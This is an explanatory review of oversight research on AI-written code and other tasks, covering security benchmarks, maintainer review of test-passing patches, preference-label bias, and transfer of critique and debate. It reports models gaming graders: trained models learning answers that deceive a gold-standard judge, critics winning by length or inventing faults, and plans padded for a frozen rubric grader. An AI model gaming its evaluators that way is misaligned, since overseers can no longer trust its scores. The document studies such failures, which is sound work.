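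The critique that McAleese and colleagues reproduce recommends `os.path.commonpath`, which compares whole directory names and so distinguishes "/safedir_old" from "/safedir". With that change, the function above would still accept a link inside "/safedir" that points to a file elsewhere, because `abspath` doesn't follow links. The repaired function would pass a security test that tries only "/safedir_old/secret", despite this flaw.

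This fault is a borderline case. The task forbids opening files outside the directory, so an ordinary test suite could have included "/safedir_old/secret". Testers tend to miss such inputs because they write functional tests with a cooperative user in mind. *Detect Repair Verify for Securing LLM Generated Code* (2026) uses functional tests to check that authorised use succeeds, and security tests to check that hostile requests are refused without unsafe side effects.

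If the suite contains only the three ordinary tests, the answer key lists the program as correct, so rejecting it because of the critique counts as a false rejection.

### How much passing code is insecure

Several recent benchmarks run functional and security tests on the same AI-written code. One of them, *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026), has 450 tasks built from 150 real vulnerabilities in seven programming languages. For each vulnerability, an agent fills in missing functions in one task, rewrites whole files in another and rebuilds a larger part of the project in a third. The instructions describe what the code should do but never mention security. Hidden functional tests then check the program's behaviour, and hidden security tests carry out a known attack on it.

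| Agent's model | Passed functional tests | Passed both suites | Insecure share of working programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 91.1% | 25.1% | 72% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.1% | 24.7% | 72% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 89.3% | 22.0% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 | 87.1% | 21.3% | 76% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 73.6% | 18.0% | 76% |
| Kimi-K3 | 91.3% | 16.4% | 82% |

The table shows how often agents avoid security mistakes that functional tests are known to miss. Every task comes from a place where human developers had already made a security mistake, and the researchers kept only cases in which the vulnerable code passed the functional tests. The shares are therefore not estimates for AI-written code in general.

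One task resembles the safe-directory example. The agents had to complete parts of LocalAI, a program for running AI models, including a function that fetches a file from an address the user supplies. GPT-5.6 Sol's version passed all 12 functional tests but failed all 11 security tests, because it would read any file on the server and return the contents. The developers' own fix adds a single check that the file is inside the models directory, which none of the six agents included.

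In another task, Kimi-K3 rebuilt a service that imports settings from an uploaded archive. It wrote 33 checks of its own, found a problem with corrupt archives and fixed it. None of its checks tried a malicious archive, and the finished service let an attacker create files on the server.

The LocalAI instructions did not require the missing check, so an auditor who expects the task description to justify each expected result might call the security tests unfair. A competent programmer would know not to let strangers read the server's files, but other cases are less clear, such as which details about a user a web page may reveal. The agents did worst where security depended on such an unstated policy. Only 0.7% of their attempts were both working and secure when the danger was exposing information, compared with 34.3% when it was a memory error, which a check in the code itself can prevent.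 Adding the security tests to the correctness key would label many programs wrong for breaking rules that neither the model nor the judge had seen.

Wu and colleagues reran four of the agents with one added sentence asking for secure code. The share of GPT-5.6 Sol's programs that passed both suites rose from 24.7% to 46.2%, with almost no loss of function. Two other models gained 16 and 17 points, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro gained only one. An experimenter who mentions security in the answering model's prompt will therefore give the judges a different mix of faults to find.

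The gap is smaller on shorter tasks. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues, 2026) followed seven model families through three releases each, using the 119 short tasks of *CWEval* (2025). Each of the 32 models wrote 100 programs per task, again without being told to consider security. For the newest flagship models, between 13% (GPT-5.6 Sol) and 28% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) of all programs worked but were insecure. Since 94% of Gemini's programs worked, about three in ten of its working programs were insecure.

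GPT-5.6 Sol's functional score exceeds its combined score by 13 points on one benchmark and 64 on the other, so the gap depends heavily on the choice of tasks.

Newer models write more secure code. The gap for OpenAI's flagships fell from 30 points to 13 over the three releases, but Google's barely changed because its models improved at writing working code about as fast as at writing secure code. Some faults persisted across almost all the models. Nearly all of their working programs, for example, wrote a user's text to a log without removing line breaks, which lets an attacker forge log entries. The fix takes a single step, so the models evidently can apply it but fail to recognize when it is needed.

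### Attacks that security tests miss

A security test suite can detect only the weaknesses that someone thought to test for. BaxBench consists of 28 specifications for web applications, with functional tests and attacks written by experts. *AutoBaxBuilder* (von Arx, Mündler and colleagues, 2025) used a system driven by GPT-5 to write new attacks for the same specifications, and ran both sets of attacks on the same programs. The new attacks marked more than twice as many programs as insecure as the experts' attacks did. They included more variants for 11 of the specifications and covered additional kinds of weakness for six.

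Among 2,227 programs that passed both sets of functional tests, the new security tests missed 164 that the experts' attacks had caught, mostly because they did not check whether passwords were stored as plain text. The researchers inspected all 71 new security tests and found one unsound. Attacks meant to exhaust a server's resources were often spurious in both sets, so the researchers left them out of the main results. Reviewers often disagreed about whether an attack was thorough enough, so "secure" in such a benchmark means only that the program withstood a particular list of attacks.

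Security tests can also reject safe programs. *Security Tests as Executable Specifications for LLM Code Generation* (2026) warns that a safe program may behave differently from the one the tester had in mind. Functional tests can conflict with security requirements. In *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026), models were given written security requirements, and their code began to pass the security tests on 23 tasks in the DualGauge benchmark, but it failed at least one functional test on 17 of those tasks. Some of the functional tests used values that the task had not stated and that violated the security requirements.

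Other tests search the source code for particular words instead of running an attack. Wu and colleagues had to rewrite the tests they inherited from an earlier collection because many worked this way, and a program could pass some of them by adding the right comment. They checked their new tests for this flaw by running them on the vulnerable program with the lines of the fix pasted in as comments, and dropped any task whose security tests this program passed.

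Static analysers search source code for patterns associated with known faults without running it, so nobody has to write attacks. They are easy to apply to thousands of answers but unreliable as ground truth. Santos de Moura and colleagues recount an evaluation of code by GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant, in which a popular analyser found the targeted weakness in 18% of samples and manual inspection found it in 74%. Analysers also raise false alarms. *Many Tools, Few Exploitable Vulnerabilities* (2026) reviewed 246 analysers and found that only 11.8% were claimed to have detected even one exploitable vulnerability.

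### What maintainers reject

No input can demonstrate that a program is hard to maintain in the way that an attack can demonstrate that it is insecure. Maintainability depends on who will have to change the program and on the project's conventions. *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (Gao, Tahir and colleagues, 2026) describes duplicated logic and inconsistent style as common problems. If the same calculation appears in four places, all four may pass their tests today, but a programmer who later corrects only three of them will leave a bug behind.

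In March 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published a study of how the people who run software projects judge patches that pass the tests. Four active maintainers from three projects in SWE-bench Verified, two from scikit-learn and one each from Sphinx and pytest, reviewed 296 AI-written patches covering 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. The patches came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. The benchmark's tests had passed 265 of them. METR included the other 31, which had failed, to check whether the tests were rejecting good patches.

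The maintainers reviewed the patches on GitHub, as they normally would, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one. They either accepted the patch or requested changes, and gave their main reason. METR also had them review 47 of the original human patches. The projects had already accepted all of these, but the maintainers accepted only 68%. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a 34% rate becomes 50%.

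The models' average acceptance rate was 34.9 percentage points below their average test score before this adjustment and 24.2 points below it afterward (standard error 2.7). Even with the adjustment, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

METR sorted the rejections mainly into three groups: patches that did not fix the reported problem or contained bugs, patches that broke other code, and patches that worked but were too verbose or ignored the project's standards. The 24-point difference therefore includes both errors that better tests might have caught and faults that functional tests do not check. Claude Opus 4 passed the tests more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many of the additional passing patches were rejected for quality alone. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mostly in quality, and GPT-5 was substantially weaker than the Anthropic models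 in that respect.

The size of the difference is less certain than its standard error suggests. The 68% figure is based on 47 patches, so chance could move it by about 13 points in either direction, and METR's error bars do not include this uncertainty. METR also assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests. The 31 failing patches support this assumption, since they covered 27 tasks and the tests had wrongly rejected a valid patch on only one of those tasks.

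METR does not claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable patches. The models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human contributors usually revise their work after a review. Better instructions might also have fixed many of the faults. The reviews were somewhat artificial too. Maintainers could not use their projects' automatic checks and may have recognised some of the old human patches. METR told them to ignore missing tests, which favoured the models. The study covers one benchmark and one way of running the agents, and the newest model it tested dates from 2025.

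METR also found that the maintainers' acceptance rate was rising 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but it considers this evidence weak. When it counted only models that were state of the art when released, the difference was 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1.

These maintainers rejected between half and two thirds of the AI patches that passed the benchmark's tests. In an oversight experiment that used those tests as its answer key, each of these would have counted as a false rejection, and the maintainers would have looked like poor judges. Their verdicts would not make a reliable answer key either, since they also rejected about a third of the patches that their projects had previously accepted.

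### How style affects preference labels

Style can change a judge's verdict without changing any test result. If the faulty median program had the comment "averages the two middle values for even lengths", a hurried judge might believe it, but the program would still return 3 for the list 4, 1, 3, 2 and fail the same test.

*Learning Code Preference via Synthetic Evolution* (Liu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) examined how well people's choices match measurable qualities, using pairs of programs in which one was measurably better. Eighteen developers took part, and three judged each pair. The table compares their majority verdicts with those of Llama 3.1 405B, one of the best models at the time.

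| Quality | Pairs | What decided the better program | Developers | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 660 | Tests | 84.9% | 68.9% |
| Speed | 352 | Number of processor instructions | 74.9% | 78.3% |
| Security | 207 | Static analyser | 59.7% | 99.0% |

The developers scored low on security mainly because they called 73.9% of the pairs equally secure, and the researchers counted each tie as half right. When the developers did choose, they picked the secure program about 87% of the time. None of them reported low confidence in their labels, despite the many ties. The models' near-perfect scores also call for caution, because GPT-4o wrote the secure version of each program by repairing the vulnerable one, and the repairs may have been easy to recognise.

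Liu and colleagues removed comments from all these programs. When they put the comments back, one of the preference models they had trained fell from 63.0% to 59.1% on correctness and another from 59.5% to 53.3%. Neither had seen comments in training, which may explain part of the drop. After training with comments, the first model scored 52.1% and the second 60.5%. Comments can clearly affect how a model judges code, but the size and even the direction of the effect vary.

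The Bradley-Terry formula shows how such a bias enters a reward model. Suppose judges choose a correct program over an incorrect one 80% of the time when the two look alike, a lead of about 1.39 points, and choose a well-commented program over an uncommented one 70% of the time when both are correct, a lead of about 0.85. If the two effects add up, an uncommented correct program leads a well-commented incorrect one by only 0.54 points, and judges choose it 63% of the time. If instead only the correct program has comments, they choose it 90% of the time. Training a language model on these scores would reward it for adding comments whether or not its programs improved.

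Unless the experiment is about style, an experimenter can limit the problem by removing comments and formatting every program the same way. If comments must stay, they should appear equally often on correct and incorrect programs. Otherwise judges may appear to recognise errors when they are responding to presentation.

Some preferences have no right answer. Liu and colleagues also asked developers which of two programs they would rather use, and only 145 of 309 tasks yielded pairs without conflicting votes. *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (2025) separates preferences with a verifiable best answer, such as correctness and security, from those without one, such as conciseness. It puts speed in the second group, although Liu and colleagues measured it. Both positions make sense because counting instructions shows which of two programs is faster on given inputs, but not whether a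 faster program exists.

### What pass/fail labels cannot teach

Replacing preference labels with test results removes the influence of style, but it also removes any information about security and maintainability. Suppose a reward model is trained only on whether programs passed their tests. If insecure programs that check only the start of a path and secure programs that properly check the directory always pass, the scores that best fit the labels are the same for both. If the secure programs sometimes fail a badly written functional test, the reward model will learn to score the insecure ones higher.

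Using the tests directly as the reward has the same effect. *SecureVibe* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) compared a stronger and a weaker coding agent on tasks where both had passed the functional tests. The weaker one, Qwen 3.5 35B, was less than half as likely to plan and test for the relevant security risk, and tended to stop once its code passed the functional tests. The researchers then trained the weaker agent with a reward of 1 for a program that passed both the functional and security tests, 0.5 for one that passed only the functional tests, and −0.5 for one that failed both.

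In this method, the model attempts a task several times, and each attempt is compared with the others:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose all eight attempts at a task work, but only four are secure. A reward based on functional tests alone gives all eight the same score, so the model learns nothing from the group. With the graded reward, the average is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.25, so secure programs get an advantage of +1 and insecure ones get −1.

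The gains were uneven, and most came from an earlier stage in which the model imitated examples that included security planning and testing. On web applications, the share of programs that both worked and were secure rose from 18.5% to 32.2% after imitation and 33.9% after the reward training. On new features for existing projects, the share was 13.3% at the start, 12.7% after imitation and 14.0% after the reward training, which is within the variation between runs. During training, about 30% of web application attempts earned the full reward, compared with only 15% of feature attempts, so the model had fewer successful features to learn from.

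### Recording other qualities beside the key

An experimenter who cares about security or maintainability should label each answer separately for those qualities. The safe-directory program could then count as passing the functional tests but failing on security, and a judge could give a separate verdict on each. *SoK* (2026), a review of research on secure code generation, recommends reporting several scores together because each can mislead on its own. A model that solves only five tasks out of a hundred, all of them securely, scores 100% on the share of its working programs that are secure, and a program that does nothing can pass every security test.

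| Quality | Measurement | What it can miss or distort |
|---|---|---|
| Correct behaviour | Functional tests | Inputs that nobody tested |
| Security | Attacks on the running program | Attacks that nobody wrote |
| Speed | Processor instructions on fixed inputs | Slow cases outside those inputs |
| Maintainability | Blind review by people who know the project | Differences between reviewers |

The people who audit a random sample of the passing answers for missed errors can also look for security faults and poor style. They should record these separately from ordinary bugs, because a bug means the test suite needs repair and poor style does not. METR's use of human patches is worth copying, because without the 68% baseline, readers would have blamed the models for some rejections that reflect how strict the maintainers were. At least two people should review some of the same answers so the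 experimenter can report how often they agree.

The judges' instructions should also state what counts as a reason to reject an answer. If judges are asked "Is this code good?", one may reject a program for its variable names and another may accept it because it works. A better instruction is to reject a program only if it gives a wrong result on an input the task allows, and to record any other concern in a separate field. Critics need the same instruction. If they raise security objections when the answer key records only whether the program works, judges who reject a working program because of those objections will be marked wrong.

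An answer key that covers only correct behaviour is still right for some experiments. If an experiment tests whether critiques help people notice wrong outputs, style labels would add disagreement between reviewers without helping to answer that question, and security labels would make a judge's score depend partly on knowledge of attacks. The conclusion must then be limited to correctness, because the developers in Liu and colleagues' study usually recognised the correct program but seldom noticed which one was more secure.

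Some tasks suit a narrow key better than others. The median function reads a list of numbers and returns a number, so it raises few security concerns. The function in the safe-directory task is partly meant to keep people out of other directories, so an experimenter needs tests for "/safedir_old/secret" and for links that lead outside the safe directory, even when measuring only whether the program works.

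## Whether results carry over to tasks that cannot be checked

Anyone who wants to use critiques or debate to supervise research plans, advice or long reports has to rely largely on experiments with other kinds of task. The argument runs as follows:

1. Assistance makes judges more accurate on tasks with an automatic check, such as code.
2. The way it helps does not depend on the task having such a check.
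3. Assistance will therefore also make judges more accurate on tasks without one.

The evidence that assistance helps on code is mixed. Debate helped in only three of five pairings of models, and the evidence that critiques help people find bugs is clearer than the evidence that they improve verdicts. Even a large and reliable gain on code would not establish that assistance helps on tasks that cannot be checked without the claim about how assistance works. Elasky and colleagues call that claim a hypothesis, and their experiments do not test it.

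*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes crisp tasks, where people can verify success and experts reliably agree, from fuzzy ones, where the criteria are unclear and reasonable experts may differ. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise. For example, almost anyone can tell whether a picture contains a bus, though it is hard to specify exactly what makes the answer right. The difficult ones are those on which human judgement is systematically wrong, and the paper argues that AI safety research includes many of them.

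### What the help depends on

The best reason to expect the results to carry over to tasks that cannot be checked is that the judges in these experiments never see the answer key, so their verdicts would be the same if no key existed. Only the experimenter needs to be able to check the answer itself, because a judge can reach a verdict by checking the objections to it.

In code, confirming that a criticism is true usually also settles whether it matters. When a critic says that the median program fails on the list 4, 1, 3, 2, the judge can work through that input, and if the critic is right, the program is wrong. But suppose a research plan tests a new way of teaching fractions by comparing exam results at two schools, and a critic objects that the pupils at one school had better marks to begin with. The judge can confirm this from the plan, but still has to decide whether the difference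 invalidates the study or only weakens it.

People can notice a fault and still disagree about its importance. *CoworkerBench* (2026), which tests AI agents on simulated workdays, compared judges' written reasons with a list of requirements the agents had failed. Even for requirements every reviewer had considered fair, a judge called the failure a problem but excused it in 14% of cases.

Bowkis and colleagues expect the same difficulty when a debate breaks a large question into smaller ones. Some of these, such as how much an experiment on one model reveals about another, will still need judgement. Breaking up the question helps only if people answer the parts more reliably than the whole, and nobody knows how often they do in safety research.

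The judge also has to combine the answers to the smaller questions. Suppose ten papers each double the odds that a model is safe. If the papers are independent, even odds become 1,024 to 1. If all ten rest on the same evidence, the odds are only 2 to 1. The judge could therefore be far too confident even if a critic found no fault in any single paper. According to Bowkis and colleagues, existing debate methods have no good way to handle this because they assume that the answers combine simply.

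Competition problems also state everything the program must do, while users' requests usually leave some requirements out. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe coding agents that start work without asking about unstated constraints, and users who then reject the result and explain again. A critic can't refute such a program with a failing input until someone decides what the right output is. Advice is often even harder to check, because the right answer may depend on what the person wants.

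Models have also had much more training on code and mathematics, where developers can reward correct answers automatically. A critic may therefore have less of an advantage over the judge on research plans, and Elasky and colleagues' debates helped only where the critic had such an advantage. Judges also fail in different ways on different tasks, even checkable ones. On the logic puzzles, they erred mostly by adopting the answering model's view of the problem, and on code mostly by taking shortcuts.

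Many fuzzy tasks contain faults that are easy to confirm once someone points them out. Elasky and colleagues mention a hidden causal assumption in a proposal, an uncontrolled factor in an experiment and a contradiction between two sections of a report. For example, if two sections give different sample sizes, at least one is wrong, regardless of what experts think of the report as a whole.

Training a critic on code also improves it on other tasks. *Critique-Coder* (2025) reports that a small model trained partly to critique programs scored 6.1 points higher than the original model on four kinds of logic problem, and 4.0 points higher than a version trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. In *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a critic trained only on programming tasks scored 64.3% on a benchmark that also covers general knowledge, reasoning and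 mathematics, though it did better on the code questions. But logic problems also have definite answers, so these results provide little evidence that the improvement would carry over to critiquing research plans or advice.

### CriticGPT outside code

McAleese and colleagues trained CriticGPT mostly to find bugs in code, then tried it on answers from ChatGPT's training data that one rater had called "flawless". Most of these answers did not involve code. When the critic reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer alongside the critique. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer said the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate exercise without critiques, a second rater gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers.

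The two figures describe different sets of answers. Suppose that 60 of 1,000 "flawless" answers are bad enough that any second reviewer would mark them down, and that the critic flags 250 answers, including all 60. Reviewers would then mark down 24% of the flagged answers even if they never read a critique. This would be useful evidence that the critic can pick out bad answers outside code, but not that its critiques help people judge them.

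If the critic had instead flagged answers at random, the increase would most likely have come from the critiques. They might have helped reviewers notice real faults, or persuaded them of faults that weren't there. Without an answer key, the experiment can't distinguish these explanations. A cleaner comparison would randomly assign flagged answers to reviewers with and without the critique, include some unflagged answers, and have experts who had not seen the critiques settle the disagreements.

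The critic also had some indirect exposure to such answers, because the reward model used to train it had also been trained on ordinary ChatGPT comparisons.

Critiques are harder to judge when the faults in the work are not already known. Even on code, the contractors in McAleese and colleagues' study often disagreed about which of two critiques was better, and they agreed much more when they had a description of an inserted bug.

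### Fact-checking with a key made by people

Fact-checking falls between code and research plans in how easily answers can be checked, since no program can label the claims but trained people can usually settle them. *Human-AI Complementarity*, the Google DeepMind study, used 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers to users. Three trained raters labelled each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and the study treated the majority label as correct. The researchers discarded a sentence if any rater thought it did not need checking, which probably removed some of the less clear cases.

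An AI fact-checker that searched the web, quoted sources and reasoned about each claim agreed with the key on 87.7% of the sentences. People recruited online agreed with it 75.1% of the time. The researchers then looked at the 280 sentences on which the AI was least confident, where its accuracy was only 60.5%. They compared nine kinds of help with no help, using separate groups of about 72 people. These are five of the ten conditions:

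| What people saw | Accuracy | When the AI's verdict was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | 68.7% | No significant change | No significant change |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | About 45% |
| AI arguments for both verdicts | 64.9% | No significant change | No significant change |

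The 45% follows from the other figures in its row and the AI's accuracy of 60.5%. People who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts did very well when the AI was right, but worse than chance when it was wrong. Quoted evidence helped when the AI was right and did no detectable harm when it was wrong. It was also the only kind of help that significantly raised overall accuracy (p = 0.023).

That result is weaker than it looks, because the researchers tested nine kinds of help. Even if none of them worked, nine independent comparisons would have about a one in five chance of producing at least one p-value this low. When they repeated the comparison with a bonus for accurate raters, the advantage of evidence was 3.5 points, which was not significant. By a later round, practice had raised unaided accuracy on the full set to 82.7%. Evidence no longer helped on the difficult sentences, and showing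 the AI's full output, with its verdict and confidence, made people significantly less accurate than having no help.

The researchers also combined AI and human judgements. The AI decided the sentences it was confident about, and a majority vote of people who had quoted evidence decided the rest. This gave 91.3% accuracy, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone. However, the researchers chose the confidence threshold using the same sentences, and some raters had practised in earlier rounds.

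A judge can inspect a quotation, like a failing input, without trusting the assistant. The temporary success of quoted evidence fits the idea that assistance works by giving judges something to check. The arguments for both sides did not help, but this was a weak test of debate because the researchers had not trained the model to argue both sides, and people had to read about twice as much text as with any other kind of help.

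### The same help on both kinds of task

The most direct test would give the same judges the same help on checkable and uncheckable tasks. *When Helping Hurts and How to Fix It* (2026) comes closest, as it compares debate results across several tasks. Debate often raised accuracy by 8 to 16 points when the critic could test its objections by calculating, running code or applying the rules of chess. On open-ended questions and on medical reasoning without access to the answers, its effects were mixed or negative. The paper's explanation is that a critic under pressure to object invents faults when it has no evidence, and the answering model accepts them.

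This supports the doubts about transfer, but some of the tasks come from different studies, with different models and methods. In these debates a model revises its own answer after criticism, whereas in an oversight experiment a separate judge decides whether to believe the critic. Some of the critics could run tests, but Elasky and colleagues' critics could not.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tests debate with human judges on a less clear-cut subject, using 121 claims about COVID-19 that experts had checked against scientific papers. The researchers chose the claims partly because reliable sources could verify them, so this study also tests debate on questions with known answers.

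Training adds a further risk. Kenton and colleagues' debate training worked on mathematics, but they warn that model judges may be much worse at telling persuasive arguments from sound ones on subjective questions. Even in mathematics, their preliminary critics quickly learned to win by writing at length, until the researchers limited the critiques.

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) shows how training can appear to succeed when it has failed. A large "gold-standard" model supplied labels to train smaller judges, which were then used to train other models. Models trained with judges that reasoned before deciding scored well with the gold-standard model, but they did so by learning to write answers that deceived it. These answers also deceived the AI judges of a popular benchmark. An experimenter who had only the gold-standard scores would have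 concluded that the training had worked.

### Rubrics for research plans

When a task has no check, a rubric can take its place, as in rubric-graded mathematics. Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) applied this approach to research plans in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*. A model read published papers and extracted from each a research goal and a rubric of ten features that a good plan should have. The researchers then trained a Qwen model to write plans, and a frozen copy of the original model graded them against the rubric.

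To test the result, 25 machine learning experts compared plans for 100 goals, with three experts per goal. They preferred the trained model's plans in 70% of comparisons and considered 84% of the rubric items necessary. But they more often found the trained model's plans less feasible and less clear to carry out. A list of necessary features can also miss a flaw that would make a particular plan fail, and the 84% figure does not measure such omissions.

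Someone still has to apply the rubric, and a panel of three leading models agreed only weakly with the experts, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.297 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). If two verdicts were equally common, that would mean agreeing about 65% of the time. As training continued, the scores given by the frozen grader kept rising after those given by a stronger model had stopped improving, and the plans filled up with unnecessary detail. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) likewise found substantial errors when leading models checked research reports and coding work against detailed rubrics.

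More explicit requirements can make grading more consistent. In *CoworkerBench*, a model judge with a list of checks agreed with a human reviewer more often than two reviewers agreed with each other. But agreement on the listed checks doesn't show that the list is complete, so an experimenter could also ask experts whether the whole plan is sound.

### Experts and later outcomes

Experts can also provide the ground truth, at least for a random sample of the answers. Bowkis and colleagues recommend tasks that experts can judge easily but non-experts cannot, as in the sandwiching design. The experts should not see the AI assistance, because a persuasive critique could mislead them too.

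In *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (2026), three economists or quantitative social scientists assessed all 280 outputs of an AI research system against a common rubric, without knowing which version of the system had produced each one. Their agreement, measured by kappa, averaged 0.67. If there were two equally common labels, two experts with that level of agreement would disagree on about one output in six, so a judge who differed from one of them would not necessarily be wrong. Experts can also share a mistake. Bowkis and colleagues cite the widespread belief among nineteenth-century physicists that light travelled through an invisible medium called the aether.

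Events sometimes supply a better key than opinion. In *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), researchers carried out ideas that reviewers had already rated on paper, some from people and some from AI. Reviewers then noticed missing comparisons, high costs and poor generality that they had almost entirely overlooked before. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) gives the average ratings for effectiveness:

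| Source of the ideas | On paper | After execution |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| People | 4.83 | 4.78 |

The AI's lead disappeared. Its ideas ended up rated lower, though the difference was not statistically significant when each idea counted as one observation. An experimenter could show the original proposals to some judges with critiques and to others without, and test whose ratings better predict the results. But a good idea can fail because someone carried it out badly, and the final ratings still came from reviewers.

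Waiting for results is slow, and Goel and colleagues consider it infeasible for most open-ended research. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using completed research published after the model's training cutoff, so that the experimenter knows results the model has not seen. These results are also an incomplete answer key, because a published success does not show that a different plan would have failed, and many failures are never published.

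These methods could also test directly whether checkability matters. Judges could read a research report with its code and data, with or without a model's critique, and say whether the code produces the reported numbers and whether those numbers support the conclusion. The experimenter can check the first answer by running the code, but experts or later replications would have to settle the second. Because the critic, the judges and the report would be the same for both questions, a critique that improved only the answers about the code would be evidence that results from checkable tasks do not carry over.
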